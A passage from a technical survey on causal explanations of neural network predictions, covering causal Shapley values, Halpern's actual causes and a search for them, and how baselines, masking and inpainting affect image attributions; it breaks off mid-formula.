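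Janzing and colleagues' position is more convincing for explaining the network itself. A causal Shapley value can give credit to an input with a weight of zero, and it would change if the climate changed, even if the network did not. Michiels and colleagues say the same of their own method and do not recommend it for finding a model's peculiarities. Reporting the direct and indirect parts separately avoids most of the confusion, because a reader can see that the season contributes −400 on the winter day, all of it indirectly.

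### What happens if the graph is wrong

Total effects also require causal knowledge that the network cannot supply. Heskes and colleagues show this with four graphs that fit the same data on two features. Applied to the winter day, they give the following values for season and temperature:

| Assumed graph | Causal, all orders | Causal, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Season affects temperature | −400 and 200 | −800 and 600 |
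| Temperature affects season | 0 and −200 | 0 and −200 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0 and −200 | 0 and −200 |
| Each affects the other | −400 and 200 | −400 and 200 |

Seasons clearly affect temperatures, but the causal relationships between some other inputs are less obvious. Obesity and sleep apnoea may affect each other, or they may share a genetic cause. When a network predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone, a causal explanation attributes part of the prediction to obesity if the two affect each other, but none of it if they only share a genetic cause.

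Users do not have to specify the full causal graph. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that asymmetric Shapley values can use a single known cause by keeping only the orders that put it first and weighting those equally. To compute causal Shapley values with the software package described in *shapr* (2025), the user puts groups of features in a rough causal order and specifies, for each group, whether hidden common causes explain the correlations within it. If the user puts all the features in one group and attributes their correlations to hidden common causes, the result is the marginal Shapley values. The marginal version therefore also follows from assuming that no feature affects any other.

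Michiels and colleagues tested their method on causal graphs with errors introduced. Removing or reversing arrows made the results worse, while adding false ones did almost no harm. When a hidden common cause affects the features, the method attributes that cause's influence to the features' direct effects.

### When an effect in the network reveals a cause

So far the question has been how features affect a prediction. Scientists often want to go further and learn from a trained network what causes the thing it predicts. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give conditions under which this is possible. They consider yes-or-no inputs and calculate the average of

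f(xᵢ = 1, other inputs unchanged) − f(xᵢ = 0, other inputs unchanged)

over the data. This is the two-valued form of the ACE from the previous section. Their theorem states that the average is non-zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the target, provided that four conditions hold:

- The model reproduces the probability of the target for every combination of inputs.
- The data are faithful, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it.
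- The data include all the direct causes of the target.
- No input is a consequence of the target.

The reasoning is that if the inputs include all the direct causes of the target and none of its consequences, the other inputs add no information about the target, so an accurate model doesn't use them. Users need to know only that no input comes after the target, not how the inputs affect one another. For example, a biologist may know that gene activity precedes the production of a protein without knowing which genes regulate which.

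Half of the theorem is too strong, however, because a cause's positive and negative effects can cancel, as they can in any ACE. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two causes is present, and 0 otherwise. If the second cause is present in half of the cases, the first has an average effect of zero. Faithfulness excludes this example if the two causes are independent, but not in general if they are correlated.

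Suppose hospital records contain both the prescribed and the administered dose of a drug, and the two are always equal. Only the administered dose affects recovery, but both doses carry the same information, so a network trained to predict recovery may use either or both. If it relies on the prescribed dose, nothing in the data can correct it.

If the prescribed and administered doses differ in a few cases, the data are enough to tell which one affects recovery, but training may not find it. Suppose recovery equals the administered dose, and training penalises the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 1/2 on each dose fits almost as well as the correct weights (1 on the administered dose and 0 on the prescribed dose) and halves the penalty. A network with equal weights predicts recovery almost perfectly, but the prescribed dose appears to be a cause.

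**Unobserved causes.** Cheng and colleagues mention the familiar correlation between ice cream sales and drownings. Suppose someone drowns on 10 per cent of hot days and 2 per cent of cool days, and that half of all days are hot. Sales are high on hot days and also whenever there is an advertising campaign. A network that sees sales and campaigns but not the weather will predict as follows:

| Sales | Campaign | Probability of a drowning |
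|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 2% |
| High | No | 10% |
| High | Yes | 6% |

High sales appear to raise the risk of drowning by 8 percentage points. When sales are high, a campaign appears to lower that risk by 4 points, because the campaign could explain the sales, which makes it less likely that the weather was hot. Cheng and colleagues show that one can detect the second error by checking whether campaigns and drownings are independent overall, as they are here.

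They do not count the first result as an error, because they accept an observed consequence of a hidden cause as a substitute for that cause. This substitution may help someone check whether a model makes sense, but it would mislead someone choosing a policy, since banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

Cheng and colleagues rule out causal conclusions if a hidden cause has no observed causes or effects among the inputs. This seems too strict, because if such a cause is independent of the inputs, it acts as noise. It makes real causes harder to detect but does not make non-causal inputs look like causes. Their simulations fit this view. With 40 variables and logistic regression, increasing the number of such hidden causes from two to six reduced the model's accuracy from 78.9 to 65.0 per cent and the recovery rate for direct causes from 82.9 to 70.4 per cent.

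When the data included every variable, the corresponding score was close to 100 per cent. The printed formula could never give less than 100 per cent, so the score probably measures the share of true causes the method found. In that case, wrongly identifying other variables as causes would not lower the score.

**Consequences of the target.** *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a network that predicts diabetes from two variables, G and C. Both diabetes and C affect G. C has no effect on diabetes, yet high values of C receive negative attributions. For example, suppose that G is the sum of C and the target, which is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for others. The network can then predict perfectly by calculating G − C. Raising the input C by 1 lowers the prediction by 1, and raising G by 1 increases it by 1, although neither causes diabetes. Both inputs are useful for prediction, and an explanation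 that reports these effects is accurate, but it would be a mistake to advise patients to increase C because of it.

The last condition is easier to meet when a network learns to copy a labelling process. People choose the label for a photograph after looking at it, so the pixels cannot be consequences of the label. If the network is accurate and the other conditions hold, an input that affects the network's prediction is also a cause of the label people give, though not necessarily of the object's real identity.

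Cheng and colleagues also tested their measure on simulated insurance data with known causes. The target was the cost of repairing the customer's car, which depended directly on the damage, the car's value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6 per cent accurate. The six inputs with the largest average effects in the logistic regression all described damage or theft. In the random forest, three of the top six described the severity of the accident or the cost of the other car, which are not direct causes. An expert who knew the causes could use this difference to choose between the models.

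## The actual causes of a single prediction

Suppose a bank's network outputs 1 (refuse) for every applicant who has missed a payment or has high debts, and 0 for everyone else. One applicant in five has high debts. If the bank recorded a missed payment on every form, it would refuse everyone, and if it recorded none, it would refuse 20 per cent. A missed payment therefore has an average causal effect of 0.8. Yet missed payments played no part in the refusal of an applicant who has high debts and has always paid on time.

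An average effect can support the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer, but it doesn't determine whether David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines actual causes, which are the causes of a particular event such as David's cancer.

The simplest definition is the "but for" test used by lawyers, under which one event caused a second if the second would not have happened without the first. For a network, the test takes one extra run. Changing the debts of the applicant who always paid on time turns the output from 1 to 0, so the high debts caused the refusal. But the test fails for an applicant who has high debts and also missed a payment. Changing either fact alone leaves the output at 1, so neither counts as a cause, although an applicant with neither problem would get the loan. Occluding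 one input at a time fails in the same way, because it gives both inputs an attribution of zero.

### Three conditions

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's version of 2015 is simpler. It counts a set of facts as an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The facts are true in this case, and the outcome occurred.
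2. Changing the facts would change the outcome, if one also holds some group of other variables at their actual values. The group can be empty.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The contingency is the set of variables held fixed. The candidate variables X have the actual values x, and the contingency variables W have the actual values w. The second condition requires that, for some other values x′, the outcome does not occur under do(X = x′, W = w).

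For the applicant with both problems, no single change reverses the refusal, whatever else one holds fixed. Changing both facts reverses it, so the missed payment and the high debts together form one actual cause, and each is part of it. If the network refused only people with both problems, changing either fact would reverse the decision, and each would be an actual cause by itself. Halpern makes the same comparison using the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match.

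Under the earlier versions, the missed payment was a cause by itself even when either problem alone was enough. The contingency could include values that the variables did not actually have, so one could set the debts to low, and the missed payment would then make a difference. This led to odd results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version, it is at most part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

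Contingencies are useful when one cause gets in before another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws, and Suzy's rock does not hit

the bottle breaks = either rock hits

Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, so her throw fails the "but for" test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, which makes her throw an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because removing it does not save the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed.

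### A high-risk loan applicant

Strobel, Azeem and Leue apply this definition to networks in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. In their main example, a network computes the risk that a loan applicant will default, and the bank classifies scores of 0.5 or more as high risk. The five inputs are yes-or-no facts, and an SCM relates them:

high income: X₁ = U₁

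high expenses: X₃ = X₁ ⊕ U₃

negative cashflow: X₂ = (X₃ and not X₁) ⊕ U₂

guarantor: X₅ = U₅

unsecured exposure: X₄ = (X₂ and not X₅) ⊕ U₄

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two", so a background factor U leaves the usual result unchanged when it is 0 and reverses it when it is 1. The applicant has U₁ = U₂ = U₄ = 1 and U₃ = U₅ = 0. These values give a high income, high expenses, a negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network's score is 0.66.

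To test a candidate cause, one changes its value, works through the equations and runs the network on the result:

| Change | Held fixed | Input (X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, X₅) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.66 |
| No high expenses | Nothing | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.41 |
| No negative cashflow | Nothing | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 or more |
| No negative cashflow | X₄ = 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Below 0.5 |
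| No high income | Nothing | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 or more |

High expenses are an actual cause without any contingency. Removing the negative cashflow also switches unsecured exposure on, and the applicant remains high risk. Removing the negative cashflow while holding unsecured exposure at its actual value of 0 changes the classification, so negative cashflow is also an actual cause. High income is not an actual cause. Removing it also removes the high expenses, but the network gives a higher score to an otherwise identical input without a high income, and no contingency brings the score below 0.5.

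Negative cashflow needs a contingency only because of how the background factors enter the equations. For this applicant, U₄ = 1 means that negative cashflow prevents unsecured exposure and that removing the negative cashflow creates some. It would be more natural if whatever protected the applicant from unsecured exposure kept doing so. The equation "X₂ and not X₅ and not U₄" expresses that and gives this applicant the same actual values. With this equation, unsecured exposure would stay at 0 if the negative cashflow were removed, and negative cashflow would pass the "but for" test.

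Treating the five inputs as independent would give the same two causes for this applicant, but it can give different causes for others. Strobel and colleagues describe another high-risk applicant, who has no high income and no negative cashflow but does have high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. In the SCM, the lack of a high income is an actual cause by itself, because changing it also changes expenses and cashflow and produces the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). The high expenses and the unsecured exposure together form another cause, with cashflow held fixed. If the inputs are treated as independent, no single change is enough to change the prediction, and the causes are the three possible pairs of income, expenses and exposure.

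### Searching by bounds and branching

In a search for all the causes, each variable can belong to the candidate cause, belong to the contingency, or follow its equation, so n variables give up to 3ⁿ combinations. Five variables give 211 combinations with a non-empty cause, and 28 variables give about 23 trillion. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete even for a cause with one variable, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

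Strobel and colleagues save time by testing many contingencies at once:

1. Choose a candidate set, starting with single variables. Skip any set that contains a known cause.
2. Reverse the candidate's values. For every other variable, leave open whether it keeps its actual value or follows its equation.
3. Compute an interval for each variable that covers both possibilities, and pass the intervals through the network to get a lower and an upper bound on the score.
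4. If the lower bound is at least 0.5, discard the whole group of contingencies. If the upper bound is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, pick one open variable, split the group into its two possibilities and repeat step 3 for each.

The order in step 1 guarantees that every cause is minimal. After finding one contingency for a candidate, the search continues until it finds the smallest one.

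To get intervals from logical equations, the method rewrites them as arithmetic. "a and b" becomes ab, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and a ⊕ b becomes a + b − 2ab. These formulas agree with the logic when a and b are 0 or 1. The resulting intervals can be too wide, which leads to extra splitting but not to wrong answers. For example, if a and b are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, the method computes an interval from −1 to 1 for a − b, even though a − b is always 0.

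For the first loan applicant, the bounds for high income are 0.08 and 1.00, which are too far apart to show whether it is a cause. Splitting on cashflow and then on expenses gives four groups, all with scores of at least 0.5, so the search rules out high income. For negative cashflow, the search needs only one split, on unsecured exposure. It discards the half in which exposure follows its equation and confirms the half in which exposure stays at 0.

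In the worst case this takes longer than checking every combination, because the search also visits groups that it later has to split. It saves time only if it can settle large groups early. Strobel and colleagues therefore split on the variable with the widest interval. With 26 variables, the search finished every run using this rule, but ran out of time on at least two thirds of the runs with each of six other rules.

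### Results

The main tests used random SCMs with networks of 480 hidden neurons. Each size had nine runs with a limit of 180 seconds, and an output counted as different if it changed by more than 0.3. The comparison included a heuristic search, from *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), that does not guarantee complete or minimal results.

| Method | Finished every run up to | Median time with 12 variables |
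|---|---|---|
| Bounds and branching | 28 variables | 4.6 seconds |
| Checking every combination | 20 variables | 4.8 seconds |
| Heuristic search | 12 variables | 37.1 seconds |
| Integer programming | Failed one run with 6 | Over 180 seconds |

With 30 variables, a third of the runs exceeded the limit, and with 34 all of them did. The size of the network hardly affected the running time. With ten variables, the median time was about four seconds for networks with 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons.

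Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 per cent had several minimal causes, 13.0 per cent had one and 18.3 per cent had none. In the runs with no causes, the network's output must have stayed within 0.3 of its actual value for every possible combination of inputs, because reversing some inputs and holding the rest fixed can produce any combination.

Strobel and colleagues also studied a network trained on data from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps poor households in the United States buy food. The network predicts whether a review of a household's benefits would find an error. It has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and federal rules determine ten of them from the other ten. For example, a household counts as having an elderly or disabled member if either of two other inputs is 1. The network's accuracy was only 62.8 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for always giving the more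 common answer. The causes are still valid, because they explain the network's output whether or not it is correct.

The network flagged households with 11 different profiles in the test data. The search took a median of 4.6 seconds per profile and found a median of 23 minimal causes. When Strobel and colleagues removed the rules and treated all 20 inputs as independent, the median number of causes rose to 50. They describe 14.9 per cent of the 1,118 causes found this way as spurious under their SCM, because the household stays flagged once the ten dependent inputs follow the rules again.

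Calling the 1,118 sets "spurious" seems too strong. The check holds nothing fixed, whereas Halpern's definition allows all the other inputs to be held at their actual values. Negative cashflow in the loan example would fail the same check, yet Strobel and colleagues count it as an actual cause. With the other inputs held fixed, the SCM gives the same prediction as the independent version, so each of the 1,118 sets must either be an actual cause in the SCM or contain a smaller one. Ignoring the rules is harmful because it hides these smaller causes. On the random SCMs, the independent version found 59 per cent more causes, which were 20 per cent larger on average, and recovered only a third of the correct ones.

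The check does point to a weakness in the definition, because a contingency can break the rules that the SCM contains. For example, a contingency could hold "eligible" at yes while removing every fact that makes a household eligible. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already concluded that causation involves more than equations, and added a theory of what is normal. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later excluded contingencies that lead to a less normal situation than the actual one, but the 2026 search does not.

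### Causes in photographs

Researchers usually assume that no pixel in a photograph affects another. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking colour covers it. An explanation is a minimal set of visible pixels that gives the original label when everything else is masked.

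They prove that this is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, though of a different event. They start from the fully masked image, and the explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking causes the original label to be absent. No contingency is needed, because changing one pixel does not affect the others.

The two starting points can give different answers. Suppose a cat's ears and its tail are each enough for the label "cat". Starting from the masked image, the ears are one explanation and the tail is another. Starting from the real photograph, you have to mask part of both to remove the label, so the actual cause includes pixels from each. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) therefore divides an image into its sufficient and its necessary parts.

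A photograph has too many pixels for an exact search. ReX, a tool by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, cuts the image into four random rectangles and tests which combinations keep the label. It then cuts the useful rectangles into four again and continues until they are very small. It repeats the whole process from 20 random starting points and averages the results to rank the pixels. Finally, it uncovers pixels in order of rank until the label returns.

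On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ReX needed an average of 3.3 per cent of the image to recover the label from a common classifier. Rankings from LIME needed 6.5 per cent and rankings from integrated gradients 41 per cent. This comparison favours ReX, because ReX builds its ranking by testing which regions are sufficient to produce the label. ReX had mixed results on overlap with outlines that people drew around the objects. On one dataset, 64 per cent of its pixels lay inside the outline, twice the share of any other method, but on another, two other methods did slightly better.

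Looking at only one explanation can miss an error. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph of a tennis player that a network labels "racket". Two of the explanations for that label contain part of the racket. A third contains only part of the player's shorts, yet the network is slightly more confident about it than about the other two. Of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, more than 90 per cent had at least two non-overlapping explanations. The share fell to about half when each explanation had to reach 90 per cent of the original confidence.

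Researchers disagree about whether pixels are independent. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, imagine two pixels where switching on the first switches off the second. This has the same structure as the two rocks, and the "but for" test fails here too. They conclude that good explanations will have to include causal links between pixels. The papers on ReX and on multiple explanations call independence accurate for images because covering one part of a picture does not change the rest, which is the same argument Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for the ACE. Chockler and colleagues add that independence does not hold for tables of data.

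The argument is convincing, but it applies equally to the entries on a loan form if the question is about the inputs and not the real features they describe. The food-assistance data are an exception because rules compute half of the inputs from the other half before the network receives them.

### Limits of the definition and the search

The 2026 search works only with yes-or-no variables, so someone has to decide what counts as a high income. A continuous income would have infinitely many alternative values to test, and a user would have to say which are admissible. The outcome also has to be yes or no. Applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are both classified as high risk, and the causes of that classification do not explain the difference between their scores.

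The user must supply the SCM, and the search treats it as correct. Even the SCM for food assistance, which follows published regulations, leaves out deductions, state waivers and special households. The guarantee that the search finds every minimal cause holds only within the assumed SCM.

The causes also depend on which variables the SCM includes. Let m be 1 if an applicant has missed a payment and d be 1 if the applicant has high debts. Two networks that refuse anyone with either problem are

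A: h₁ = ReLU(m − d), h₂ = ReLU(d − m), h₃ = ReLU(m + d − 1), y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

B: h = ReLU(1 − m − d), y = 1 − h

If m and d are both 1 and the SCM contains only inputs and output, the actual cause is the pair in both networks. If the SCM also contains the hidden neurons, the missed payment is an actual cause by itself in network A, because holding h₂ at its actual value of 0 and setting m to 0 makes the output 0. In network B, no contingency lets a change in m alone make the output 0, and the cause is still the pair. Halpern finds the same change when he adds variables for the mechanism of the forest fire, and regards it as an advantage, because anyone who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. A list of causes for a network's prediction is therefore incomplete unless it states whether hidden neurons could be part of a contingency.

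Finally, a complete list may be too long to use. The completed runs on random SCMs produced 10,885 minimal causes, or about 95 per run. Many of these were large, and a limit of eight variables per cause would have excluded 40 per cent of them. One way to rank causes is the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and colleagues give as

1 / (number of variables in the cause + number in its smallest contingency)

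For the first loan applicant, high expenses have a responsibility of 1 and negative cashflow has 1/2. The search already finds the smallest contingencies, so the ranking takes almost no extra work. But all facts that need no contingency score 1, and in the food-assistance case about a third of the causes were single facts. Responsibility also does not measure whether anyone can act on a cause. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a cause may be a derived fact such as "eligible", which a caseworker can change only by changing the facts that determine it.

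## What counts as an intervention on an input

The effects in the previous sections all depend on setting an input to a new value. For a number on a loan form, the new value fully specifies the intervention, but it is harder to say what to set in a photograph of a zebra. Turning one pixel black is an exact intervention, but it doesn't change anything a person would name. People might want to ask about the effect of removing the stripes, but that description does not specify the new pixel values. The animal could become white, brown or grey, and a network might respond differently to each.

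### Pixels and concepts

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt argue that the pixels of an image constitute its features, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. Nobody can change a feature such as stripes without changing the pixels, so the standard do-operation does not apply to features without further explanation. They write man(I = i) for replacing the whole image with image i, and keep do() for features. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) defines do(C = c), for a feature C, as a manipulation man(I = i) to some image i with C(i) = c. Usually many images meet this condition, and the definition does not specify which to use.

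*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) uses total cholesterol as a medical example of the same problem. The total includes both low-density and high-density lipoprotein, so two diets can lower it by the same amount but affect health differently.

A score that depends on two pixels, y = 3x₁ + x₂, is enough to show the ambiguity. Let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 be their average brightness. There are many ways to lower m by 1:

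| Change | Effect on y |
|---|---|
| Lower both pixels by 1 | −4 |
| Lower only x₁, by 2 | −6 |
| Lower only x₂, by 2 | −2 |

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves when the effect of changing an average is well defined in a linear model: every permitted change that leaves the average unchanged must also leave the outcome unchanged. Here, raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 leaves the average m unchanged but raises the outcome y by 2, so the effect of m has no single value. It would have one if the only permitted changes shifted both pixels by the same amount. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) instead proposes specifying a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out the intervention.

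Chalupka and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining a feature through its effect. They put two images in the same class if setting the input to either gives the same probability of the behaviour under study, so the effect of setting the class doesn't depend on which of its images is used. For human or animal behaviour, this separates the causes in an image from correlates. It explains little about a network, because the network's output depends only on the image. Each class is then the set of images that give the same output, and the cause of the label "zebra" is that the image belongs to the set the network labels "zebra".

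Papers on saliency maps often use do-notation without settling what counts as an intervention on an input. For example, in *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) write the removal of image features as an intervention, but carry it out by multiplying the pixels by a mask, which darkens them.

### Three ways to remove a bird

Suppose someone wants to remove the bird from a photograph. Painting it grey leaves a grey silhouette, and blurring it leaves its rough shape and colours. An inpainter, a generative network that fills holes in images with plausible content, replaces it with more of the background. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) compared these methods, and also random noise, on 1,000 photographs of birds in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They then measured how often a classifier still gave the correct label:

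| What replaces the bird | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

All four replacements implement do(bird = absent), but the classifier's accuracy varies between them by a factor of six. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes the bird more effectively than grey or blur. However, noise lowered accuracy even further while leaving the bird's outline visible, so low accuracy does not prove that an intervention removed the bird and nothing else. The 8.9 per cent accuracy that remained after inpainting may not mean the inpainter failed, because a classifier can sometimes guess a species from its habitat.

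### Responses to unnatural images

Another photograph in the same paper shows a freight car, which the classifier recognises with probability 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car reduces this to 0.391. Greying out parts of the background, with the car still in view, reduces it to 0.003, which alone would suggest that the background matters more than the car. The probability falls less when the inpainter fills the same parts of the background, which suggests that much of the drop came from the grey shapes and not from the missing scenery.

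The greyed-out picture is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so training never shaped the network's response to it. The same problem lies behind the dispute over marginal averaging. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushes predictions towards unrelated classes. In an example that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, blacking out random squares of a flatworm picture makes it resemble a crossword, and the network labels it "crossword puzzle". The 2022 paper also found that this bias made explanations from LIME indistinguishable from random ones.

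Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a more worrying case in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A network correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but changes its answer to "healthy" when black squares cover other parts of the scan and the tumour remains visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class c on complete images, p(c), and on masked ones, q(c):

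bias = Σ_c q(c) log [q(c) / p(c)]

If the network classifies half of the complete scans and 90 per cent of the masked ones as "healthy", the bias is 0.37. The measure also counts reasonable changes, such as a switch to "healthy" when the mask hides the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this objection by showing that the shift persists when they avoid masking the central area, where tumours are most likely.

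One proposed correction needs little computation. It leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear function to its output scores, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the complete one. With the correction, LIME and SHAP ranked the important parts of brain scans more accurately. The aim is questionable, however, because the masks hide relevant parts too. A completely successful correction would give every masked image its original label, leaving no change in label to explain. The resulting attributions also describe the network and the correction together, not the network alone.

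Some networks can run with part of their input missing. A vision transformer processes a picture as a set of square patches, so one can drop a patch instead of painting it black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that dropping patches substantially reduces the bias. The architecture alone isn't enough, since the network in the brain scan example was also a vision transformer, but its patches were blackened.

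### The baseline can decide the answer

Even in a linear model, the replacement value can determine which input looks more important. For y = x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (6, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers y by 6, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3. Adding random noise with a mean of ½ instead raises y on average by 0.5 when added to x₁ and by 1.5 when added to x₂. So x₁ looks more important when inputs are set to zero, but x₂ does when noise is added.

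Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Back to the Baseline*. They judge an attribution by how fast a linear model's output falls as they replace inputs with a baseline, in order of attribution. Integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal if the baseline is zero, while the plain gradient is optimal if the baseline is the input with added noise. They also ranked more than 15 attribution methods this way on a large image classifier, and the ranking changed with the baseline.

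A black baseline also makes integrated gradients give every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on those pixels to recognise a black cat, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. Even a small error in the baseline colour can matter. In *AttributionLab* (2023), the true background colour of some artificial images was (20, 20, 20), which is nearly black. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed a test of accuracy with this colour as the baseline, but failed it with pure black.

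Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information without producing off-distribution images. None of the existing baselines they tested did both, and those that removed more information also produced stranger images. With many of them, the classifier was still confident of some class even when the baseline replaced the entire image. They therefore construct a baseline for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations of the network's next-to-last layer to zero. This baseline did better on both criteria, but partly by design, since they measured removal by the size of the output scores, which depend directly on that layer. Using a separate baseline for each network also makes networks harder to compare, since each is tested with a different intervention.

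Inpainting produces more natural pictures but can put back what the user wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An inpainter replacing the snow will fill the hole with more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the snow gets no credit for it. Inpainters also have trouble with large holes. When Agarwal and Nguyen used one to replace everything except the bird, it put feathers and beaks into the background. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found similar artefacts with another generator when 90 per cent of the pixels were missing.

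*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, including one in which no candidate baseline was optimal for the task. A single baseline is unlikely to suit every task, because the baseline partly defines the question being asked. To test whether a classifier depends on snow, for example, one should replace the snow with grass or sand, not with grey or other snow.

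### Changing one concept without changing others

To test whether a network that estimates income from photographs relies on age, a user needs a picture of the same person at another age. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) discusses a collection of faces in which most older people are men and most younger people are women. Age causes grey hair, but age and gender do not affect each other. An image editor that has learned only the correlations may turn a woman into a man when making her older. If the estimated income then rises, the change in gender, rather than age, may be the reason.

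Hair colour needs different treatment because age does affect it. The hair should change as it would in reality if we want the total effect of age, but stay the same if we want the direct effect. For the total effect, we must therefore know how the hair would change, and Pan and Bareinboim prove that we cannot determine this from pictures and labels, even if we also know the causal graph.

Suppose 20 per cent of young people and 60 per cent of old people have grey hair, and the two groups do not otherwise differ. The chance that a young person with dark hair will go grey is then between 50 and 75 per cent, depending on how many people who are grey when young stay grey. If all of them do, another 40 per cent of people turn grey later, which is half of the 80 per cent who had dark hair when young. If none do, 60 per cent turn grey later, which is three quarters of that 80 per cent. The second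 case is biologically absurd, but the data and the graph do not exclude it.

Pan and Bareinboim therefore offer a weaker guarantee, that the features a user cares about stay consistent with what the data and the graph allow. In an explanation, several edited pictures may then be equally legitimate versions of "the same person, but older", and the network may score them differently.

### Concepts that are not in the picture

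Interventions that remove something from an input can't measure the influence of a feature that is already absent. In the Irish setter example of Hesse and colleagues, the absence of another breed's snout raises the score, so the relevant intervention is to add that snout.

Their remedy is to compute the attributions for "Irish setter" on photographs of other breeds, which needs no new algorithm. If a spaniel's snout gets a negative attribution, its presence lowers the score for "Irish setter". They also search for the image patches that activate a neuron least, to find what suppresses it.

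To test whether such patches really suppress a neuron, they took the 100 images that activated each neuron or filter most and inserted a patch into a random corner. The average activations in the last layer before the classifier were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
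| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random patches control for the unnatural edges that any inserted patch creates. They have little effect on the first two networks, so the large drops in the last column come from the content of the patches. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, because random patches account for about 40 per cent of the drop.

Absent concepts matter when someone tries to remove a bias from a network. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common remedy penalises the network for giving the patch a high attribution when it predicts "benign". This stops the network from using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, but it can still use a missing patch as evidence of cancer. When the researchers put patches beside malignant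 lesions, the network classified only 17 per cent of them as malignant.

Adding a penalty for the patch's influence on the "malignant" score raised the network's recognition rate for malignant lesions with a patch to 43 per cent. On pictures without patches, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. But the network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch, about twice the rate for those with one, so Hesse and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that they had removed the bias.

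### Gradual edits and property gradients

With an image editor that follows written instructions, a researcher can intervene on a property such as fur colour without specifying any pixels. Penzel and Denzler (2025) use such editors in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. Their causal graph contains the correct label Y, another property X, the training data, the network's weights and the prediction. The training data depend on Y and determine the weights. The prediction depends on the weights and on Y, and they ask whether it also depends on X. Because X and Y may be correlated, they have to intervene on X to find out. The weights stay fixed, so any change in the prediction comes from the edited picture.

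The procedure for one photograph is as follows:

1. Give the editor an instruction, such as "change the fur color to black".
2. Increase the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the editor follows the instruction, in small equal steps. This produces a series of pictures with darker and darker fur.
3. Run the network on every picture and estimate the slope of its output at each step.
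4. Average the absolute values of the slopes. The result is the expected property gradient magnitude.
5. Shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recompute the average each time, to test whether the original order matters.

With n pictures I₁, …, Iₙ, the score is

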